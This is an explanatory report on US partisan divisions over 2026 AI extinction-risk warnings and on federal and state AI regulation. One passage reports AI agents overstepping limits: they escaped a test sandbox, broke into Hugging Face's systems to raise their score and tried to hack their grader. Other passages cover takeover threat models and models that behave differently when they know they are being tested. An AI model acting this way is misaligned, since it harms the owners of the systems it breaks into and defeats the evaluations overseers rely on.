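# Partisan divisions over AI insiders' warnings of existential risk, and how political leaders decide how much to regulate

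## Who are the AI insiders, and what are they warning of?

Since 2023, AI insiders have publicly warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and American politicians have had to decide whether to believe them and what to do. The insiders are current or former employees and executives of companies that build advanced AI, along with the field's leading scientists. The most widely seen warning came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

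Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his complaint as being that the safety work is too weak for the pressure it operates under, and that private companies should not be deciding alone to build something this dangerous. He did not call the safety work at either company fake. He said he was leaving the industry, and *Anthropic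 worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he urged other staff to rethink their work.

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would end up skipping steps. So in his post he was describing what his colleagues believed and predicting where competition would lead, not exposing any particular wrongdoing.

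### The danger they describe

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes humans to go extinct, or to survive but permanently lose control over their future. Most of the warnings are about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and about the frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Coxon was referring to systems that "will soon be superhuman", not the ones customers were using in September.

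Insiders describe two main routes to disaster. In one, people lose control of the AI itself. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs they like, rather than writing its goals directly, and then test how it behaves. A model can do well in both training and testing for reasons its developers did not intend. Getting a model to pursue what its developers want is called alignment. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on oversight of models, wrote after Coxon's resignation that researchers have no reliable way to align models, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Tests are a weaker check than they sound because models often recognise when they are being tested. Coxon told Axios that this was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

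These insiders see an unsolved research problem as urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) gave this as Coxon's reason for leaving. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, the slower work of understanding the models falls behind, and people end up relying on systems they cannot check to build systems that are even harder to check. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the result to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

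Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a concrete picture of lost control in an essay that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) covered. He imagined "self-sovereign" agents, AI programs acting on their own, that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. The last step, to extinction, is the most speculative. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a system far more capable than people, with goals that differ from theirs, would have reason to take resources and stop anyone from switching it off.

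The other route is catastrophic misuse, in which the AI follows instructions and the danger comes from the person giving them. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or run a cyberattack on a country's power grid, would give many people an ability that few now have. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main risks, along with loss of control and economic disruption. A politician who talks about "AI risk" may mean any of these. Mass unemployment would be a serious harm, but it falls outside existential risk as defined above.

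### Earlier warnings

More senior people had already said most of what Coxon said. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the largest models, and Elon Musk signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google that May so he could speak freely. He had once thought general AI was decades away, but had changed his mind.

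The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, then published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of the three best-known frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. It included no probability, date or policy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it, and a signature from 2023 doesn't show whether the signatory wants strict regulation.

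The next warnings came from people who had worked to prevent the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike co-led the company's team on controlling superintelligence until they resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A month later, a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, asked AI companies to let staff raise such risks in public without retaliation. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" as he left Anthropic's safeguards team.

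None of these departures drew as much attention online as Coxon's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted 6.1 million views for Leike's post and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first two days. Coxon attributed the difference to timing, in an interview that Gizmodo quoted. Lichtenberg agreed, and pointed to public anger over data centres, which was almost absent in 2024. He added that a claim can spread because it is already spreading, so 100 million views do not make Coxon more credible than Hinton.

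### What changed in 2026

Coxon had in mind a summer of security problems at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher. About a week after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra, its newest model, over cybersecurity concerns.

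Altman, until then a leading advocate of moving fast, called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally". On 28 July employees of the frontier labs released an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatories at first and more than 1,300 by September. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever proved necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

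Then, in September, current Anthropic employees backed their colleague Coxon, who had just denounced the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes him as writing, "This could happen in the next few years." Marks also claimed that more senior employees were more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

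These replies show that people with responsibility for the work do hold the belief Coxon described. They are weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety at a company that attracts people who worry about it. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. The July letter had signers from more companies, but a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

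### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. He had written about the dangers before, including in a 38-page essay in January that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had now concluded that spending on safety was no longer enough and that the labs "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable.

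He gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei thought the damage was minimal only because the agents were not more capable. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would still be far short of extinction, but Amodei expected the damage to keep growing if more powerful models arrived without better safeguards.

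His plan has three steps, and they ask different things of different people.

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and he asked governments to require it of the other labs.
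2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments have to help here, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying that each side complies.

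Pacing in this sense does not mean halting training. Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He likened it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, do show what can go wrong, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on that last claim. If alignment research needs a decade, or an idea nobody has had yet, two more years would help little, and Hubinger's statement that there is no plan leaves that possibility open.

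On the same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, made the requests to government more specific. She called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, "with the power to block" those that prove unsafe, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised outside evaluators the same access. Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis was more reserved, saying that the direction was correct but the details needed working through (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

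Agreement of this kind means little until someone gives something up. On the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

In November, after embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a development pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believed that AI could be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if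 it came to think otherwise. Hubinger's position is only just compatible with this, since a problem can have a solution that nobody has found yet.

### Where the percentages come from

Hubinger's figure, above 10% within a decade, was the one that politicians and reporters repeated. Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in that time was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). This is close to his earlier estimates of 10% to 20% for an AI catastrophe. His remark is milder than it looks in a headline, because he could consider the figure reasonable without adopting it.

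The percentages people give for the risk of extinction from AI are degrees of belief, which express how strongly a person expects something, much as betting odds do. An insurer who says that a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year uses records of past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Some people arrive at their percentages by feel, after years of working with the models. Others split the question into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results.

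The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from 2021 that looked ahead to 2070. He put the chance that people could build AI capable of strategic planning and action in the world at 65%; that they would have strong incentives to do so, at 80%; that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, at 40%; that some of the unsafe ones would seek power in damaging ways, at 65%; that this would grow until humanity had permanently lost control, at 40%; and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, at 95%. Multiplied together:

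0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result is about 5%, but the inputs are opinions. Someone who thinks safe AI is much harder to build could raise the third number from 40% to 80% and get about 10% without disputing any observed fact. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Surveys collect many such opinions, but they don't measure the risk itself. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and about 17% of those contacted took part. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified that this would happen through people losing control of AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts had put the two questions to different random groups, so individual researchers may not have contradicted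 themselves, but the gap shows how much an answer can depend on the phrasing.

Amodei has a different objection. He argues that a fixed probability treats building AI like rolling dice, when the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so any honest estimate has to state what it assumes about their conduct. Hubinger's 10% might be his forecast if things carry on roughly as now, or it might already include the effect of rules he expects governments to pass. Events can't easily prove him right or wrong either, because someone who says 10% already thinks humanity will most likely still be here in 2036. The figures are good evidence that informed people regard the danger as real, but they are far too rough for a legislator to judge from them whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

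### Insiders who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. He has long called the extinction talk nonsense. He argues that the desire to dominate others evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence, so engineers can build capable machines without it. He has also argued that language models understand too little of the physical world, and plan too poorly, to become a threat. The first argument remains unsettled, but the second is much less convincing after what OpenAI's agents managed to do at Hugging Face.

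Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models and which would lose sales in a slowdown. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Huang understood Amodei to believe that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, but Amodei denies ever saying so. Huang argues that developing a technology in the open, where others can examine it, is what makes it safe. In January 2026 he added that talk of the end of the world scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. He is mostly arguing about the effects of the warnings, and he doesn't address whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

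In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called people who spread doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In 2024 he argued for open models, which anybody can download and run. He said that many outsiders can inspect such models for faults, and that if everyone has access to similar systems, large institutions with more computing power can hold off bad actors with less. He saw more danger in a few companies keeping the best AI to themselves. He has since moved somewhat closer to those who warn of the risks. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A year later Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026).

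## Where did each party stand before September 2026?

When Coxon resigned, a Republican president had spent 20 months removing AI rules and trying to stop states from writing their own. Most Democrats in Congress wanted more rules but had not agreed on which. In 2023 it had been hard to tell the parties apart on AI. They later split mainly over who should regulate it and over what Republicans saw as left-wing bias in the rules, and the question of whether AI could kill everyone played little part.

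### Both parties listened in 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" and suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain capability threshold. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows senators of both parties responding favorably to the idea.

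Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, went further than most of the Democrats. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a regulator's permission, and wanted an agency that could grant and revoke AI companies' licences. Altman agreed. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham and two more Democrats, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency. The resistance came from IBM's Christina Montgomery, who wanted rules for particular risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Graham told her he could not understand why she saw no need for one.

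Durbin, a Democrat, and Graham, a Republican, also each said they did not want to repeat with AI what Congress had done with social media. Congress had left the platforms alone in their early years, and Section 230, a law that shields them from liability for what users post, still protected them when children came to harm.

Extinction barely came up at the hearing. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, quoted an old line of Altman's calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but did not elaborate. Two weeks later he signed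 the Statement on AI Risk. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spent much of her time asking how OpenAI would pay musicians such as Garth Brooks for the use of their songs. In 2025 she led a revolt against her own party, partly over the same issue.

Nobody voted that day, so a senator could sound open to regulation without political risk. Durbin himself doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise.

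That autumn the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, convened nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang came to the first, in September. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. One of the last forums, in December, dealt with alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Complaints about the format also crossed party lines. Hawley and the progressive Democrat Elizabeth Warren both objected to senators hearing from technology billionaires behind closed doors. In May 2024 the four organisers published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. They left any binding rules to the committees, and none became law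 that year. The parties had therefore agreed that AI should be regulated, but had not tested whether they agreed on how.

### Biden's order becomes a Republican target

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, acting without Congress. Its main safety requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government what it was training, how it protected the model from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

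No public model was known at the time to have crossed the higher threshold, and a company that did cross it only had to report. The government gained no power to deny companies permission to train or release a model, so Biden demanded less of developers than Graham had proposed in May.

Republicans still attacked the order, though much of their criticism concerned other parts of it. Biden had also told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms and to look after workers' interests. At a rally in Iowa that December, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order and linked it to the censorship of Americans' speech. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The platform, which did not mention catastrophic risk, was the first formal position a national party took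 against an AI safety measure.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in the same document. New presidents often do this on a smaller scale, so the revocation alone is weak evidence of how Republicans weighed the safety tests. Three days later he signed a second order directing officials to find and undo whatever agencies had done under Biden's order.

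Vice President JD Vance explained the reasons for the new policy on 11 February, at an AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules for their own benefit. When a dominant company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whom the regulation would help. By that reasoning, Altman's plea to be regulated, which had impressed Durbin, was a reason to be wary of granting it. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain under a Labour government. Vance also promised that AI would make American workers more productive and would not replace them, which was meant to reassure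 a group within his own party that would soon cause trouble.

### The ban on state AI laws

With no federal law on AI, states had begun to write their own. A federal rule that overrides state laws, or bars states from making them, is called preemption. In May 2025 House Republicans added a preemption provision to Trump's large budget bill. Under it, no state or locality could enforce a law regulating AI for ten years.

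The first votes followed party lines. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to Hogan Lovells' *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement*, three Republicans, including Jay Obernolte of California, argued that Congress would write a bipartisan federal law well before the ten years ran out. Democrats including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez replied that the states had acted only because Congress had not. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10 Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) reports that the committee defeated the amendment on a party-line vote and then approved the measure 29 to 24 on 14 May, with Democrats united in opposition. S&P Global (2025) noted that the session split the parties on a subject they had previously agreed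 on. The vote on Pallone's amendment is the clearest partisan vote of the period because it concerned only AI.

MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill* reported that the full House passed the budget bill 215 to 214, with one member voting present. That vote is much weaker evidence of each party's position on AI, since members were also deciding on taxes, Medicaid and the border. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained the ban on state AI regulation and would have voted no if she had.

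Senate Republicans were passing the bill through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but allows only provisions that affect the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban on state AI regulation to federal broadband grants. That made the ban less acceptable to some Republicans. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that they objected because their own states had AI laws they valued and because the ban put popular internet grants at risk. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's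 senior Democrat, counted 17 of those governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

Blackburn and Cruz then negotiated a compromise, and the Congressional Record (2025) prints the text. It would have worked like this:

- The government would offer states a new pot of $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. A state that took any of it could not enforce laws regulating AI for five years.
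- A state that took the money and broke the pause could lose grant funds, and the clause did not limit the loss to the new money.
- States could go on enforcing general laws on subjects such as child safety online and the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided these placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

The last condition let companies argue in court that almost any child-safety law burdened them unduly. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the night of the vote. On the Senate floor she said that Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology, while states were already protecting children and entertainers. Cruz blamed outside pressure and said the deal's enemies included China, the Democratic governor of California, a teachers' union leader, transgender groups and others who wanted to "mandate woke AI". He added that Trump had called the deal "terrific".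 Neither mentioned extinction or loss of control.

Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell to strike the ban. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also sponsored it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

The vote count makes the Senate look far more united than it was. Cruz had just withdrawn his compromise. He proposed a voice vote, which leaves no record of names, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn insisted on a roll call, and Cruz then voted to strike his own provision. Once the ban was certain to fall, a Republican had little to gain by defending it. With 47 Democrats and allied independents against the ban, four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it. *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful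 bill* (2025), published by the technology news site *The Markup*, reports that a handful of Republicans rebelled, citing deepfakes, jobs and the rights of states. How many Republicans truly opposed the ban is unknown. On the next roll call, over tax credits for wind and solar power, the same senators split 47 to 53 along party lines.

Blackburn voted for the budget bill itself and Collins voted against it, and Vance broke a 50–50 tie to pass it. The House accepted the bill without the ban by 218 to 214, with every Democrat and two Republicans opposed, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

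### From the Action Plan to the December order

Three weeks after the defeat, on 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 federal actions to speed up AI development, build data centres and export American technology. One action revived part of the failed ban without a vote, by saying that agencies should consider how heavily a state regulates AI when awarding AI-related funding. The plan also stated that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work. It called for research on interpreting and controlling these systems, and for government experts to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. So by mid-2025 the administration accepted some of AI insiders' claims about the technology but rejected binding duties as the response.

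In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, again met resistance from both parties, and gave up in early December without a vote.

Trump then signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. In it, he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and made three objections to state laws. He said that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and that some state laws regulate activity outside the state. His example of bias was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms.

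A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so the order put pressure on the states instead. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. Child safety, one of the issues Blackburn had raised in July, was the first exception listed.

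No legislator voted on any of this, so the order is evidence of Trump's position more than his party's. Sanders and Schneier argued in a March 2026 essay, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, that the order had clarified where factions within both parties stood, although few leaders of either party had taken a strong stand.

### January to August 2026

The pressure had some effect in the states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills for fear of losing broadband money, and that the White House directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah, some of whom were writing AI rules. Yet the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming onerous state laws, and legislators of both parties introduced more AI bills than the year before.

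The administration won its first court victory in Colorado. On 9 April Musk's company xAI sued to block the law Trump had singled out. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that, according to Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. But Colorado kept regulating AI, and on 11 August its attorney general proposed rules to carry out the Colorado AI Act, according to Proskauer's *State AI Laws*.

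In Congress, Republicans now disagreed about what should replace state laws. Blackburn published a draft federal law on 18 March, and the White House released its own framework for legislation two days later. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* found that both sought to avoid a patchwork of state laws and protect minors, but differed on liability and how far to preempt state law. Blackburn also wanted to settle by statute how copyright applies to AI training, while the White House would have left that to the courts. In 2025 she had refused to suspend state protections without federal ones to replace them, but she had never objected to preemption itself. At the 2023 hearing, she had regretted that Congress had not adopted it for online privacy.

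On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a bipartisan 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act and asked for comments before introducing it formally (summarised in Clary and Szewczyk (2026), *Congress Takes Aim at AI*). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that Trahan's involvement put her at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were building their own AI agenda for the midterm elections. In the same week, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that was weaker than an earlier version, which had stricter oversight of developers and evidently had some support within the administration.

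The parties still cooperated on smaller matters. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that the committee approved bills on subjects such as making federal data usable by AI, and adopted amendments from members of both parties by voice vote. By the summer of 2026, the parties' leaders were divided over preemption but hardly at all over technical standards and research.

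### Factions inside the parties

In *The AI factions*, Kate Gage (2026) of the Higher Ground Institute sorts American AI politics into six camps: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Some of these consist more of donors and campaigners than of elected politicians, and several have supporters in both parties, but they still help to explain the votes.

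Technology-friendly Republicans have set their party's AI policy since January 2025. In Gage's account, the Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects the dominant companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace state laws. The Tech Right's money comes largely from venture capitalists and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Cruz argued for much of this agenda in the Senate, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser, did so in the White House. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) sums up Trump's approach as building faster, regulating less and beating China.

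Populist Republicans, including Hawley, Blackburn, Greene and Steve Bannon, distrust AI companies. Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed an international appeal in 2025 to stop the development of superintelligence. Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?* describes this wing as afraid that AI will concentrate power in an unelected corporate elite and weaken national sovereignty, and places Vance between it and the technology investors. Religious and family groups are also part of the opposition. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told *The Daily Signal*, a conservative outlet, that the family, not the AI industry, is fragile and needs protection (*Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*).

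These populists could block a bill in July 2025 because the governors joined them, and many of those governors were defending their states' powers more than attacking technology companies. The populists had much less influence over the president. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that a group called Humans First claimed to speak for Trump's base, and that a source familiar with the administration replied that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". An administration trying to play down its critics would say this whether or not it was true, but the December order supports the source's claim.

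Among Democrats, the camp Gage calls AI Safety comes closest to sharing the insiders' concerns. It holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that frontier labs need binding rules now, and that both parties must take responsibility for the issue. Its best-known elected Democrat was Scott Wiener, a California state senator who in 2024 wrote SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

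That bill also drew opposition from business-friendly Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and seven other House Democrats from California urged Newsom to veto it. Many of them represented districts where technology companies are large employers, though they also argued that the science of testing models was too immature to write into law. Trahan fits less easily in this group. She has pressed for tighter rules on social media, and her willingness to accept preemption in exchange for federal duties puts her closer to the camp Gage calls Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills.

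Labour-minded Democrats focus on jobs and on who owns the technology. Gage's AI Populists, who draw money from technology workers and teachers' unions, think the problem is who controls AI. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, represent this view in Congress. Some politicians fit only loosely into any one faction. Blumenthal, for example, voiced this group's central worry in 2023, when he called the loss of jobs his biggest nightmare, but he has since worked with Hawley on AI policy.

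By August 2026 Casar was planning for a Democratic majority in the House and hoped to work with libertarian Republicans on limiting AI surveillance. In early September, days before Coxon's post, he and Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development. Democratic leaders had not adopted that position or settled on another.

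## How did politicians answer the warnings of September 2026?

President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and six days after Coxon's post he called the danger a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed guardrails but wanted the companies to supply them. Some Republicans publicly disagreed with the president. Most Democrats who spoke up agreed that the matter was urgent, but they had no common plan.

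### The first days

Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September. The next day Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican in the House, wrote on X that Congress "needs to convene a special session on AI", but she did not ask for any particular rule. By Thursday, Reuters was reporting that lawmakers wanted new rules, in a story BNN Bloomberg ran as *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Solender reported that dozens of members were calling for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans.

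Politicians responded with very different proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a person could shut them down. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent, deliberate policymaking. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee that could subpoena witnesses. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, were working on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Sanders said that he and Casar would soon introduce a bill for the ban and pause they had proposed, which was the only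 one of these proposals that would have stopped any AI development. Basu reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

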